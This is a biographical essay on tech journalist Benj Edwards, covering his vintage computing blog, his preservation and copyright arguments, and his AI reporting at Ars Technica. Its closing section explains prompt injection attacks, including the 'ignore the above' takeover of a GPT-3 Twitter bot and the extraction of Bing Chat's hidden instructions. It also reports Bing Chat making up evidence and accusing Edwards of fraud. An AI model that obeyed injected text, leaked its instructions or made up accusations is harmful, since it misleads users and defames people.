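# Benj Edwards: from computing historian to AI reporter at Ars Technica

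## Who is Benj Edwards, and how did he begin writing about old computers?

Benj Edwards (born 1981) is an American technology journalist from Raleigh, North Carolina. In 2005 he founded Vintage Computing and Gaming (VC&G), a blog on computer and video game history that he still runs. For about fifteen years he wrote about old machines and their makers for magazines and websites. In August 2022 he became the artificial intelligence reporter at Ars Technica, a technology news site founded in 1998 and owned by Condé Nast. Much of his work there covered large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His job ended in early 2026, when Ars Technica retracted a story he had co-written because it contained quotations fabricated by an AI tool, and then fired him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026).

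Most of what is known about how Edwards started comes from one conversation, *VC&G Interview* (McCracken, 2015), recorded for the blog's tenth anniversary. The interviewer, Harry McCracken, was not neutral. He had bought a story from Edwards for PC World in 2007, was editing him at Fast Company when they spoke, and did the interview at Edwards's request for Edwards's own site. Edwards was also recalling events from ten to thirty years earlier. His posts from 2005 are still online, so readers can check parts of his account against what he wrote at the time. The two mostly agree, but not everywhere.

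### A collector at twelve

In 1981 Edwards's father bought an Atari 800, a home computer, so that Edwards's older brother could learn BASIC, a programming language for beginners. Edwards used it to play games. When the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) became dominant in the late 1980s, he was puzzled that his friends had never played the Atari games and that nobody talked about them anymore. He also turned to older games because new NES games cost $50 to $60 each, while second-hand games from the previous generation were far cheaper.

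Edwards began learning BASIC himself around 1990. His father thought an older machine would be easier to learn on, and found an Apple II Plus for $100, with disk drives and some games, at the amateur radio swap meet they visited nearly every year. A page of handwritten programming notes survives from that machine, and Edwards dated it to 1990 or 1991 in a 2016 post that appears in Vintage Computing and Gaming's *[ Retro Scan ] Dune II*. He has stayed interested in the Apple II. In November 2026, *Apple II Agent* (Edwards, 2026) described a setup that lets an AI model write programs on a later computer from the same family.

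Edwards began deliberately collecting old computers around 1993, when he was about twelve. By then nearly everyone was buying PCs that ran the same software, and people were throwing away the incompatible machines of the 1980s (Commodore, Atari, the TRS-80). Edwards told McCracken he thought people would throw out the old machines, forget what had come before and regret it. His father, whom Edwards has described as an electronics engineer, collected old cameras, and Edwards also wanted a collection of his own.

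Edwards had given the same account ten years earlier. In the blog's introductory post, preserved in Vintage Computing and Gaming's *Archive for November, 2005* (2005), he wrote that he had been collecting since he was twelve and "didn't want history to be lost." Both statements are his own, so they show that his story is consistent but not much more. In the later account, he also says that he discarded many IBM machines in the late 1990s because they all seemed alike to him, and that he later wished he had them back.

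From 1992 to 1998 he also ran a bulletin board system (BBS), a home computer that other people dialed into with a modem, typically to leave messages and swap files. He would have been about eleven when it opened. His handle was Red Wolf, to go with his brother's Blue Dragon, and he later used it again.

### Songs to order

Before he wrote about computers, Edwards tried to make a living from music on the web. He had the idea for Request-A-Song.com in 2000 and launched it on 1 October 2002. Visitors submitted only a song title, and Edwards or his brother Jeremy wrote and recorded a song to fit it, then posted it as an MP3. Some songs took less than a day from request to release. Edwards (2012), in *Experimental Music Site Request-A-Song.com Turns 10*, counted 134 songs by the end, 100 of them his own, with names like "Butter Ghost" and "Violent House Panda." He thought about 40 of the 134 were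 really good and about 20 were not so great.

Edwards tried several ways to make money from the site, but none brought in appreciable revenue. He sold advertising first, then CDs and merchandise. In October 2004 he opened an online store with songs at 88 cents each, and as a last resort he wrote a few custom songs for a fee. He says he was too early. Few people over 20 had ever played an MP3, many listeners had slow dial-up connections, and after the fight over the file-sharing service Napster, most of the public took "online music" to mean piracy. In the site's first month, one hosting company threatened to take it down because the company banned all MP3 files, and Edwards had to phone and explain that he owned the songs. There was also no YouTube or Facebook to spread the word, so he spent most of his money on advertisements at the humor site Something Awful.

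All of that is believable, but obscurity can't be the whole explanation. The press list on Benj Edwards's website includes a Billboard article from June 2003 and two pieces in the Raleigh News & Observer, which is more attention than most two-man bands get. The price was also a problem. At 88 cents each, he would have needed to sell more than 1,100 songs a month to take in $1,000 before costs.

By 2005 he was attending college only sporadically and the site had stopped growing. He told McCracken that he was depressed at the time and unsure what to do next. He had a rented server and an unused domain name, vintagecomputing.com, which he had registered in 2000.

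### The Generation NEX

In 2005 Edwards read a lot of blogs, including the gaming site Joystiq, which had a regular category for old games. There he learned that Messiah Entertainment, a small Los Angeles company, planned to release a $60 console called the Generation NEX that would play original NES cartridges. In its May announcement, which GameZone ran as *Messiah Debuts Generation NEX Console* (2005), the company promised a machine 1.5 inches tall with built-in support for wireless controllers. In a July press release, it invited buyers to enjoy "all your favorite" games for the NES and the Famicom, its Japanese counterpart. Edwards ordered one in August.

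By his account, writers at Joystiq, Kotaku and IGN were meanwhile praising a console they had plainly never used. His own console arrived at the start of November. On 2 November he opened the blog with a couple of introductory posts, partly so that he wouldn't seem to have come out of nowhere, and the next day he published the post he had started the blog to write. He signed it RedWolf because he wanted some distance from his reputation as a musician.

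*A False Messiah* (Edwards, 2005) is a rude and quite specific review. Edwards found that the sound was off in most of the games he tried and the colors looked strange in all of them. *River City Ransom* opened with garbled colors, although Messiah had listed it as working, and *Castlevania III* produced a blank green screen. He suspected that the company had repackaged a cheap Asian clone, suggested "Generation SUX" as a better name, and gave it 4 out of 10. He acknowledged that he had tried only some of his games and had not tested the wireless feature.

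Other owners soon backed him up in the comments. One reported the same faults in color and sound, and another found a heatsink rattling around inside the case. A third reader pointed to a technical forum whose members had examined the insides and concluded that the NEX used a "NES-on-a-chip," the single-chip imitation found in most cheap clones, although Messiah had advertised a custom design. One blogger liked the console, and Edwards answered him politely.

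Then the review spread. Edwards had sent the link to Kotaku, Joystiq and several other blogs, and he recalled that all of them ran it. Gizmodo's *Generation NEX* repeated the complaints about garbled games and the inaccurate compatibility list. It credited only Kotaku, whose headline had borrowed the "SUX" joke, and didn't mention Edwards's blog, which was a few days old.

Two weeks later the online shop Lik-Sang dropped the NEX and emailed the customers who had preordered it. Edwards posted the email on 18 November, and it is still in Vintage Computing and Gaming's *Archive for the 'Remakes & Reproductions' Category*. The shop cited bad reviews in the press and linked to two examples, one by Edwards and one on Gizmodo, which had relied on Kotaku, which had relied on Edwards. Edwards noticed at the time that the shop had counted his review twice, and he found it funny.

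Edwards's later memory differs from the record here. In 2015 he told McCracken that the shop had pulled the console "with nothing but my one review as a source." But the email opens with Lik-Sang's own disappointment in a sample it had tested and presents the reviews as confirmation, as Edwards himself reported in 2005. He also remembered the whole press turning against the NEX, but IGN ran a friendly review in December. When the technology forum Slashdot shared that review in *Reincarnating the NES*, someone replied with a link to Edwards's post. Edwards is the only source for the statement that Messiah was floundering within months and later went out of business.

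The core of the story holds up despite these corrections. Edwards called the episode "a startling and dramatic lesson about how news on the Internet worked." He meant that a single post could have real consequences, and that blogs citing each other can make one source look like a consensus. The post brought his blog more visitors in a day than Request-A-Song.com got in a month. In the comments under the review, he had already complained that news sites were repeating Messiah's press release "without taking Messiah's claims with a grain of salt." Several blogs then repeated his review in much the same way. This time the claims were right, but only the owners commenting on his review had checked them.

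### What the blog was for

In his blog's first post, Edwards wrote that people were living through "the most important and exciting transition in human history," as computers entered every part of life, and that later generations would need to be able to look back and see how it had happened. Any game system at least five years old or out of production could count as vintage, and he included mechanical calculators and typewriters as ancestors of the computer. He admitted a strong bias toward home machines over the big institutional ones.

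Edwards's early posts include reviews of gadgets and shops, scored in "Shiny Marbles," and a guide to replacing the worn connector that makes an old NES blink instead of starting. A running joke featured Ulaf Silchov, a fictional correspondent with shaky English, whom some readers found offensive. The early interviews include a February 2006 post, kept in Vintage Computing and Gaming's *Archive for the 'Design' Category*, with the hobbyist who made *Mario Adventure*, a new game built by modifying *Super Mario Bros. 3*.

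The longest-running feature was Retro Scan of the Week. Every Monday he posted an advertisement, a manual page or something similar that he had scanned himself and retouched by hand. He bought old computer magazines for it in bulk on eBay, and they arrived in 200-pound boxes. Edwards (2011), in *One Scan Per Week for Five Years*, counted 263 entries, which means the series began in late January 2006, though he told McCracken it began in March. Kotaku's *Five Years of Archiving Video Games' Retro, Silly Past In Print* marked the same anniversary. The weekly schedule lasted until 2016. Other people had started putting whole magazines online long before then, and Edwards came to think that the scans mattered less than the memories readers shared in the comments.

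### Advice from Tom Halfhill

Edwards also found a mentor in 2006 while looking for old magazines and other source material. He emailed Tom Halfhill, a former senior editor at the computer magazine Byte, hoping that computer publications kept archives of old product photographs. They didn't, but Halfhill volunteered at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California, and invited Edwards to meet him there that fall, at the Vintage Computer Festival. By email and in person, Halfhill explained how freelancing worked, including how to handle contracts and what rates he had been paid. The McCracken interview is the only source for this account. Edwards, who had no degree and no training as a journalist, called Halfhill "a very important early mentor" and said that he then began writing longer features for the blog as a résumé.

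*Why Super Nintendos Lose Their Color* (Edwards, 2007) is the best known of these. Edwards may have started it before the two men met, since Edwards (2012), in *[ Snapshots ] Behind the SNES Scenes*, dated the photographs to September 2006. He wanted to know why the top half of his own Super Nintendo's case had turned yellow-brown while the bottom half was still gray, though both halves had been in the same rooms for the same years.

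Edwards searched forums, contacted Nintendo and consulted a professor of plastics. Engadget's *Plastic discoloration* (2007) summarized Nintendo's explanation, which was that the flame-resistant chemical in the plastic discolors when exposed to heat, air or light. In *Why the SNES turns yellow*, botticus relayed the professor's answer to a bargain-hunters' forum. The professor said that common case plastics oxidize under ultraviolet light or heat, which changes their chemical bonds, coloring the plastic and making it brittle. Neither answer explains a console whose halves are different colors. Edwards guessed, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Why Your SNES Turned Yellow*, that the halves came from different batches of plastic and that "perhaps" one batch had the wrong mix of catalyst or flame retardant. He had no laboratory test to support this.

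Slashdot had found the article through a blog at Ars Technica, which hired Edwards fifteen years later. The feature drew heavy traffic, and Edwards began writing for the games site 1UP.com around the same time. Late in 2007 he sent McCracken an unsolicited piece on the ten worst PC keyboards ever made, and PC World published it. He went on to write for other magazines, and as the paid work grew he posted less on VC&G, until the Monday scan was often the only new post.

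## What did he add to the history of computing?

Few technology editors ran computer history when Edwards began pitching it. He told McCracken that he went from one publication to the next asking them to try covering the past, and that he had no competition at first. The table lists an early piece for each of his main outlets.

| Date | Outlet | Early piece |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | GameSetWatch, a games blog | "Dumb Ads of the '90s," the first in a column on old game advertisements |
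| March 2007 | Gamasutra, a site for game developers | Interview with Ralph Baer, a pioneer of home video games |
| May 2007 | 1UP | "Video Games Turn Forty" |
| November 2007 | PC World | "The 10 Worst PC Keyboards of All Time" |
| August 2008 | Macworld | "Eight Ways the iMac Changed Computing" |
| November 2008 | Ars Technica | "The Genesis of Success," on a Sega console |
| January 2009 | Technologizer, McCracken's own site | "Atari's 1984 Touch Tablet" |
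| August 2010 | PCMag | "The Secret World of Web Easter Eggs" |
| January 2013 | The Atlantic | "The Never-Before-Told Story of the World's First Computer Art" |
| December 2014 | Fast Company | "10 PlayStation Oddities" |

Edwards later remembered the GameSetWatch column as starting in late 2006, but by the end of that September he had already published sixteen installments.

He freelanced until 2020, when he took a staff job at How-To Geek, a technology advice site. After moving to Ars Technica in August 2022, he kept writing some history alongside the AI news, and by his own count had written 23 such pieces by May 2023. He also appeared on about sixty episodes of Retronauts, a podcast on old games, between 2017 and 2025. Another podcast, The Culture of Tech, ran for six episodes in 2017 and 2018, with guests such as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

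### The slideshows

Much of this work was light. Edwards wrote the keyboard piece as an ordinary article, modeled on PC World's lists of the worst technology products, and McCracken turned it into a slideshow. The slideshow became one of the most popular stories PC World ever ran, although a colleague had assured McCracken that nobody would care about bad old keyboards. By 2015, Edwards guessed that he had made about 150 more slideshows. For PCMag alone, he wrote more than twenty pieces with titles beginning "7 Forgotten," on subjects from the Atari Jaguar to Windows 3.0.

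The slideshows earned money and showed old machines to a large audience. But a list of forgotten Jaguar games mostly draws on what collectors already know. Edwards himself told McCracken that his best contribution to history would be his interviews and stories, because nobody else had them.

### Finding the people behind Lunar Lander

Edwards dated his start as a researcher to an article about the origins of *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires a rocket engine to slow a falling spacecraft and tries to land gently before the fuel runs out. By 2009 programmers had copied the game onto nearly every kind of computer. Edwards said he could find nothing in books or on the internet about where it came from, so he tracked down and interviewed the people who had made the main versions.

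Edwards's *Forty Years of Lunar Lander* (Technologizer, 2009) traces the game to Jim Storer, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts who wrote the first version in the fall of 1969, a few months after the first moon landing. He wrote it in fewer than 50 lines of code on his high school's PDP-8, a minicomputer made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The program had no graphics. It typed out the height, speed and remaining fuel, and the player typed back how much fuel to burn next. David Ahl, a DEC employee, translated it into BASIC and included it in a 1973 book of games. The book's 1978 edition sold more than a million copies, and many people learned to program by writing their own lander game.

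Jack Burness, a DEC consultant who had watched the last Apollo launch, wrote the version with graphics in ten days in 1973 to show off a new display terminal. He used figures for the real lander that he had looked up at MIT. Howard Delman, who helped create Atari's 1979 arcade game, remembered seeing a lander game with graphics at a NASA research center, and Edwards thought it was probably Burness's. Neither Storer nor Burness got any money from Atari. Storer, who had become a professor of computer science, didn't know that other versions existed until shortly before the article appeared.

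Edwards is the only source for the claim that no written record named the game's makers, and that claim is probably too strong. Ahl's book had printed Storer's program, so at least some written record existed. Edwards added the makers' own accounts and the connections between the versions.

The article also has the usual weaknesses of interviews done forty years later. One commenter remembered playing the game on Christmas Eve 1967, almost two years before Storer wrote his. Another remembered a version with graphics at the University of Miami in 1970, three years before Burness's. Either commenter could have the year wrong, and Storer's date is easier to trust because he connected it to the Apollo landings. Still, "first" here means the first that Edwards could find. The article also makes a smaller mistake in giving the burn rate as 0 to 200, since the rules it reprints limit the engine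 to 30 units a second. Edwards may have mixed up two versions.

Edwards called the piece a breakthrough and went on to use the same method for other subjects. He looked for someone who knew the person he wanted to reach, and if that failed, he guessed at a listing in the phone book and called without warning. He found that people who weren't famous were often eager to talk because they had assumed nobody would ever care about their work again. He also told them that he wanted to honor their work. This approach encourages people to talk, but it may also make a writer slow to doubt his sources.

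### Four later features

Edwards's January 2013 article in The Atlantic described a pin-up drawing that someone at IBM programmed in the late 1950s for the screens of SAGE, the American air defense computer system. The drawing survives in a serviceman's photograph. Whether it was the world's first computer art, as the headline said, depends on whether the definition includes the abstract pictures that artists were making with electronic oscilloscopes several years earlier.

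"The Untold Story Of The Invention Of The Game Cartridge" (Fast Company, January 2015) has a better claim to have changed the historical record. Before the cartridge, a home console could play only the games built into it. Edwards traced the idea back to Wallace Kirschner and Lawrence Haskel at Alpex, a small company in Connecticut. Fairchild licensed their prototype, and Jerry Lawson's team turned it into a product that a child could plug in safely. Popular accounts often credit the cartridge to Lawson, the Black engineer who led development of Fairchild's Channel F console of 1976. Edwards could draw on a long interview with Lawson that he had published in early 2009, before Lawson's death in 2011.

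In July 2015 Edwards wrote about Vector Graphic, an early small-computer company that Lore Harp (later McGovern) and Carole Ely founded in California in 1976. McCracken thought Edwards was probably the first person to interview McGovern about her computer career since the 1980s. In October 2017 Edwards wrote about Joyce Weisbecker, who programmed games for RCA as a contractor in 1976. Histories had usually named Carol Shaw, who joined Atari in 1978, as the first woman to design a video game.

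Edwards says that numerous books have cited his features and interviews and that museums around the world refer to them. Even without that influence, the interviews would be valuable because they preserved knowledge that might have been lost. He recalled waking in a cold sweat at the thought that the people he interviewed might have died without telling anyone what they knew. Lawson's death two years after his interview shows that the worry was reasonable.

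### A book about the Virtual Boy

His longest piece of research is *Seeing Red: Nintendo's Virtual Boy*, written with the game scholar José Zagal and published by MIT Press in May 2024. The Virtual Boy was a tabletop console with a stereoscopic display that showed everything in red. Nintendo launched it in 1995 and quickly discontinued it after weak sales. Edwards had written about it for Fast Company on the console's twentieth anniversary.

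The book belongs to Platform Studies, a series on how a machine's design shapes what people make with it, and Edwards warned his blog's readers that it was "definitely an academic book." Zagal and Edwards ask why the console failed, but they are more interested in what it was. They place it in a roughly century-old tradition of layered dioramas, scenes built from flat pictures set one behind another. They argue that its games had a distinct visual style, which designers hardly explored afterward because polygon-based 3D graphics took over. They also argue that a platform's meaning depends on what its audience thinks it can do as well as on its hardware. This helps explain the commercial failure, since buyers who expected virtual reality would feel misled by a set of dioramas.

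### The defense of piracy

Edwards needed old software to write about it, and he admitted that he relied on pirated collections. In January 2012, during a public fight over two anti-piracy bills in Congress, he defended the people who had made those collections. Technologizer's *Why History Needs Software Piracy* (2012) argues that if libraries wait for copyright to expire before copying old software, the data will already be lost. Floppy disks store data as magnetic charges, which fade. Edwards estimated that a disk lasts between one and thirty years, while American copyright on most software lasts 95.

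Publishers made this worse in the 1980s by deliberately putting a corrupt block of data on their disks. Copying programs that checked for errors failed when they reached it, which stopped pirates for a while but also kept honest buyers from making backups. Pirates learned to get around the protection and passed the programs on. They only wanted free software, but they left copies on so many machines that the decay of any one disk no longer mattered.

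Edwards estimated how many games were at risk of being lost. The database MobyGames then listed about 60,000 games, of which roughly 23,000 had first come out on floppy disk or cassette. He wrote that almost all of those would be gone within ten years if publishers and copyright law prevailed. His estimate is best read as an upper limit, because the 23,000 includes every such game, whether or not its publisher kept a good copy.

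Edwards expected newer software to be harder to preserve. An app store can tie a program to one buyer and one device, and the program disappears when the store closes. Pirates can't copy software that runs on a company's own servers. In the Technologizer essay, Edwards compared studying old software to archaeology. Researchers can test whether a 13,000-year-old type of spear point could kill a bison by tying one to a shaft and throwing it. A historian can likewise run a 1980s word processor in an emulator, a program that imitates an old machine, but nobody outside Google can run last year's Gmail.

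Edwards didn't want historians to depend on pirates forever. In the Technologizer essay, he suggested capping software copyright at 20 years and permanently allowing librarians to break copy protection. Alternatively, publishers could deposit unprotected copies with the Library of Congress, which might withhold them for five years to protect sales. He told readers to buy software and pay the people who made it, but also to copy anything that digital locks put at risk and eventually share it.

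The essay reached beyond the usual readers of computer history, and New Hampshire Public Radio's *Piracy* (2012) discussed it two weeks later. It also drew objections. Edwards had pointed out that *Beowulf* and Homer survive because people copied them without authorization. One commenter, David Lemon, answered that no author had been around to refuse and that the manuscripts' owners had generally agreed to the copying. Edwards replied that the works needed copying all the same. That's true, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is that software usually has a living owner who refuses permission.

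### Section 1201 and the publishers' answer

Edwards had previously defended people who broke the law, and in March 2013 he joined a campaign to change it. Writing in The Atlantic, he called for the repeal of Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which makes it illegal to get around a digital lock, even for someone who owns the locked copy. The Librarian of Congress had just let an exemption for unlocking cell phones lapse. According to Preservation Matters' *The Copyright Rule We Need to Repeal* (2013), the article argued that libraries and archives must be able to copy digital works and move them to new media without fear of legal trouble. Henry Lowood, a curator at Stanford, supported him, and Benton's *The Copyright Rule We Need to Repeal* quotes Lowood as calling the DMCA "a mess."

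Edwards overstated some of his case. In the opening, which Nextgov's *The Copyright Rule We Need to Repeal* (2013) reprinted, he warned that scholarship on culture would soon take place only at the behest of corporations and that public libraries might disappear. Thirteen years later, public libraries still exist. The law also moved a little in his direction. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *ESA opposes potential DMCA rule change aimed at preserving abandoned online games*, exemptions added in 2015 allowed libraries, archives and museums to bypass the protection on old games to preserve them.

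Rights holders' strongest objection is that a game a library can keep without costing anyone a sale competes with whatever the publisher wants to sell once people can play it at home. In an earlier dispute over a museum's plan to preserve abandoned online games, the publishers' trade group, the Entertainment Software Association, warned of "substantial market harm," according to GamesIndustry.biz. Access was the issue again in 2024, when libraries asked for permission to share out-of-print games with researchers remotely. The game industry resisted, as PC Gamer's *US copyright law forces researchers to explore extra-legal methods for game preservation* reported, and the US Copyright Office refused the request that October. The *ESA Statement on the U.S. Copyright Office's Triennial Rulemaking on Section 1201* (2024) welcomed the decision and called the current level of preservation appropriate.

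The Video Game History Foundation's *Statement on the DMCA 2024 triennial review ruling* (2024) gives the best reply. The foundation found that about 87 percent of the games released in the United States before 2010 were out of print, so most old games have no current sales to lose. Publishers can still answer that they might reissue a game later, and that the games people most want to play are the most likely to be reissued.

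Edwards's deposit scheme would meet much of the publishers' concern, because a library could lend to researchers on its own terms. But piracy worked because copies were everywhere, and the scheme would give that up. In 2012, one of his readers warned that a single official collection would be another Library of Alexandria, with everything lost if it failed. A workable law would need many libraries to hold copies, with limits on who could use them.

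### "The PC is Dead"

By 2025 Edwards's complaint had shifted mainly from history to the present. In *The PC is Dead*, Edwards (2025) argued that people had lost control of the machines they use every day. The personal computer had been a radical idea because one person could own and completely control it. He thought that control was being lost because companies track what their customers do and sell the information, and because digital locks, backed by section 1201, let manufacturers decide what a device may run and who may repair it. The piece grew out of a Twitter thread from June 2022. Edwards had been offering editorials on the subject to his employers since 2020, and two of them had turned him down.

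He makes the case mostly by comparison. An Apple II didn't track its owner or need a subscription, and a videotape didn't stop working because the publisher had changed its mind. The comparisons are fair within limits, but they make the past look better than it was. Edwards concedes in passing that Apple II software had copy protection, the practice he had blamed in 2012 for nearly wiping out a generation of programs. He also praises the Nintendo Entertainment System for requiring nothing more of its owner after the sale, but that console had a chip to reject cartridges Nintendo hadn't approved.

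Edwards called for a national privacy law, a right to repair, action against monopolies and the repeal of section 1201. Some readers wanted advice they could follow themselves, so he added a reply four days later. He wrote that technical people had protected themselves for decades with open source software and local storage without stopping the industry, and that most of his family and friends would never do any of it. He compared the problem to climate change, where recycling at home can't make up for what large companies do. He also warned that AI-generated material could pollute the historical record, a fear he had first set out in a 2020 Fast Company article on fake video.

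In November 2025, on his blog's twentieth anniversary, Edwards wrote that he worried less about preserving tech history than he had in 2005, and that there had been "a broad victory for cultural tech preservation." Ten months earlier he had written that section 1201 threatened cultural history. The two statements are consistent only if the victory is one of attitude. Many more people now value old software and work to save it, but in 2024 American libraries still couldn't break the copy protection on out-of-print games to share them remotely with researchers.

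## How did he become an AI reporter, and what did he say about AI?

For fifteen years Edwards had worried that evidence about the past would disappear. In October 2020 he wrote about the opposite danger, that forgers would add so much false evidence that nobody could pick out the real. In *Fake video threatens to rewrite history. Here's how to protect it*, Edwards (2020) asked Fast Company's readers to imagine scrolling through Facebook in 2030 and seeing two deepfakes, or forgeries made with AI. One is a 1970s interview in which Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin say they never reached the moon, and the other shows George Floyd standing up unharmed. Most people by then know that anyone can fake anything, but some viewers believe the fakes anyway, and many of the others stop caring what is real.

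Edwards called this condition "post-history." He described its beginning as a "cultural singularity," a hole torn so deeply in history that no truth comes through intact. He used the phrase once in the article and did not define it.

Historians judge a document partly by where it came from and whether other records of the time agree with it. In a "historical context attack," the forger fakes those other records too. Edwards's example is a video, circulating in 2045, of George W. Bush meeting Osama bin Laden in 2001, along with dozens of fake news stories in the style of real reporters and a fake CBS broadcast discussing the video. A historian can point out that none of the stories are in the news sites' archives, but the forger answers that someone deleted them, and the archives have enough gaps to make that believable.

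Edwards knew about those gaps in the historical record. His website lists his Atlantic articles on defunct online services (2014) and dial-up bulletin boards (2016). He had treated such gaps as losses, and now he saw that forgers could fill them with fakes.

He listed seven remedies and had doubts about several. He thought software that detects fakes would always lag behind better fakes, and he compared banning the tools to outlawing the printing press. He worked out one remedy, a universal timestamp, in the most detail. Whenever a device saved a file, it would calculate a hash, a short code that identifies the file's contents. It would send only the code to a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can secretly change. Years later, anyone could recalculate the code and look it up, and a match would show that the file had existed in that form by the recorded date. Edwards also wanted to digitize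 and timestamp all 20th-century media before forgeries became too good, and called the result a "cryptographic ark." He gave 1 January 2022 as an example date.

Edwards conceded that the ledger would stamp a deepfake as readily as a real film. It also couldn't help with unstamped files, which would include nearly everything made on computers up to then. The ark was meant to cover the older material, but someone would still have to decide what was genuine before it went in.

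Some historians shared the worry. Gibson (2021) warned in the magazine *Perspectives on History* that deepfakes threatened the integrity of primary sources, especially for recent history. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote disagreed. University of Leeds' *Deepfakes* summarizes his argument that people have manipulated photographs and film for more than a century, and that the misogyny and racism behind many fake videos deserve more attention than any "digital apocalypse." Edwards had already granted that forgery was old, but argued that it used to take time, money and skill, which kept the number of good fakes low. The distinction is reasonable, but a single cheap forgery can do enormous harm. An article from the American Historical Association cites the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a fabricated text that has fed antisemitism for more than a century.

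### The job at Ars Technica

Nearly two years later, Edwards got a job covering the technology he had warned about. Talking Biz News announced that he would start at Ars Technica at the end of August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Benj Writes Tech History at Ars Technica*, Edwards (2023) wrote that he had joined as AI and Machine Learning Reporter. He told readers of his blog, VC&G, that he now made a full-time living with health benefits, and apologized for letting the blog "wither with neglect." He also pointed them to the "retrotech" tag he had created for his history pieces at Ars Technica.

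Edwards was Senior AI Reporter by 12 November 2024, when the programmer and blogger Simon Willison posted an advertisement for an Ars Technica event that used the title. The title also appears on Edwards's articles from early 2023, but this doesn't show when he was promoted. The note beside it says that he "was" a reporter there, so Ars Technica must have updated the note after he left.

Benj Edwards says on his website that he "founded the AI beat" at Ars Technica. The trade notice shows that the site hired him specifically to cover AI, so his editors at least shared in the decision to create the beat. His own account is the only evidence that he was the first to hold it.

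### Three claimed firsts

His website also says that he wrote the first news stories about prompt injection, "the first generative AI copyright" and private medical photos in AI training data. All three stories date from his first weeks in the job, and each covered a discovery made by somebody else.

Prompt injection makes a language model ignore its instructions by inserting new ones into the text it processes. On 15 September 2022, Twitter users tried it on a bot that the jobs site Remoteli.io ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The bot's software added each incoming tweet to a fixed set of instructions and sent both to the model, so a user could take over the bot by writing "ignore the above" and then a new command. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022) appeared the next day, according to a link that Willison (2022)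 posted.

The Ars Technica article credited researchers at Preamble, an AI safety startup, with describing the flaw in a paper, the data scientist Riley Goodside with making it widely known on Twitter, and Willison with naming it on 12 September. A week after the article appeared, Jon Cefalu of Preamble commented under Schneier's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022) that he had found the flaw on 3 May and reported it privately the same day.

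Edwards has a good claim to the first news story about the hijacked Twitter bot, because Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility* says Ars Technica was the first to notice it. He can claim at most a tie for the first story on prompt injection in general, because Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained it on the same day, working from Goodside's and Willison's posts.

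His article called the technique a significant new hazard, but suggested that an attack would mostly embarrass a company and wouldn't threaten its data. That was fair for a bot that could only tweet, but it's much less true of an AI agent, which may be able to read private files and send messages.

His strongest case involves medical photographs. Ars Technica published *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* on 21 September 2022. A Californian artist who uses the name Lapine had searched for her face in LAION-5B, a huge index of web images that developers used to train image generators. She found two photographs that her surgeon had taken in 2013, though she had a signed form limiting them to her medical file. The surgeon had died in 2018, and she didn't know how the photographs had got out.

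Lapine had already tweeted about the discovery, but Ars Technica checked her records, confirmed that the images were in the index and found thousands of similar patient photographs. It also asked who could remove the images. An engineer at LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, said on the group's chat server that the index held only links, so the website hosting a picture would have to take it down. The head of Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, said that developers could reduce an image's influence on a trained model but offered no plan for doing so on request. Biometric Update's *Private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset* credited Ars Technica for the story, and PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022) quoted its interview with Lapine five days later.

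The copyright story followed in late September. Kris Kashtanova, a New York artist, had announced on Instagram that the US Copyright Office had registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel illustrated with the image generator Midjourney. Gizmodo's *Artist Claims First U.S. Copyright for Graphic Novel Featuring AI Art* says that Ars Technica "first spotted the artist's post." Popular Science's *Graphic novel with AI-generated art gets unprecedented copyright*, published a day after the Ars Technica story, credited "Ars Technica and elsewhere." Edwards was therefore early to report the registration and may well have been the first.

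Edwards's website still describes what he was first to report as "the first generative AI copyright," which is misleading. Gizmodo obtained the registration record for Kashtanova's *Zarya of the Dawn* and found no mention of AI in it. A copyright lawyer told the site that the US Copyright Office might have overlooked the question. On 21 February 2023 the office canceled the registration and said it would issue a narrower one. According to Nixon Peabody's *US Copyright Office limits registration for AI-created Zarya of the Dawn* (2023), the new registration covered Kashtanova's text and the selection and arrangement of the material, but not the Midjourney images themselves.

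### Bing Chat

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Three days later, Edwards reported that Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had used prompt injection to make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Over the following weekend or soon after, a Reddit user called mirobin had Bing Chat read an Ars Technica article about Liu's attack. The chatbot denied the story and, according to mirobin, produced made-up article titles and links as evidence that it was a hoax.

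In *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article*, published on 14 February, Edwards (2023) reported that Ars Technica had two other people run similar tests. The wording varied, but Bing Chat kept rejecting the article. In one reply, it denied being a large language model and said it was therefore immune to the attack. Microsoft had already confirmed to The Verge that Liu's method worked.

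Edwards explained this by how the program generates text, without assuming that it had taken offense. Each time the user writes something, the model receives its hidden instructions and the whole conversation so far, then produces a likely continuation. Microsoft's instructions called for a character whose reasoning was "rigorous, intelligent, and defensible." If the user is confrontational, an argument is a likely continuation. The process is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

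The article wasn't always consistent with that explanation. Its headline described the chatbot as losing its mind, and Edwards wrote that people were inviting "an artificial mind that we do not fully understand" to advise them. In the next paragraph, he warned that it might be unethical to suggest that Bing Chat had feelings. He concluded more firmly that Bing Chat wasn't ready for wide release, because people might rely on it for facts and it could slander them.

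Bing Chat soon made false accusations against Edwards himself. When Gareth Corfield of the Telegraph discussed the new article with it, the chatbot called Edwards "a liar and a fraud" and "the culprit and the enemy," and said he had doctored the screenshots. Maggie Harrison Dupré reported the exchange for Futurism on 17 February in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* and called the charges baseless. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) collected other cases of the chatbot's erratic behavior from the same week, including a declaration of love to Kevin Roose of the New York Times.

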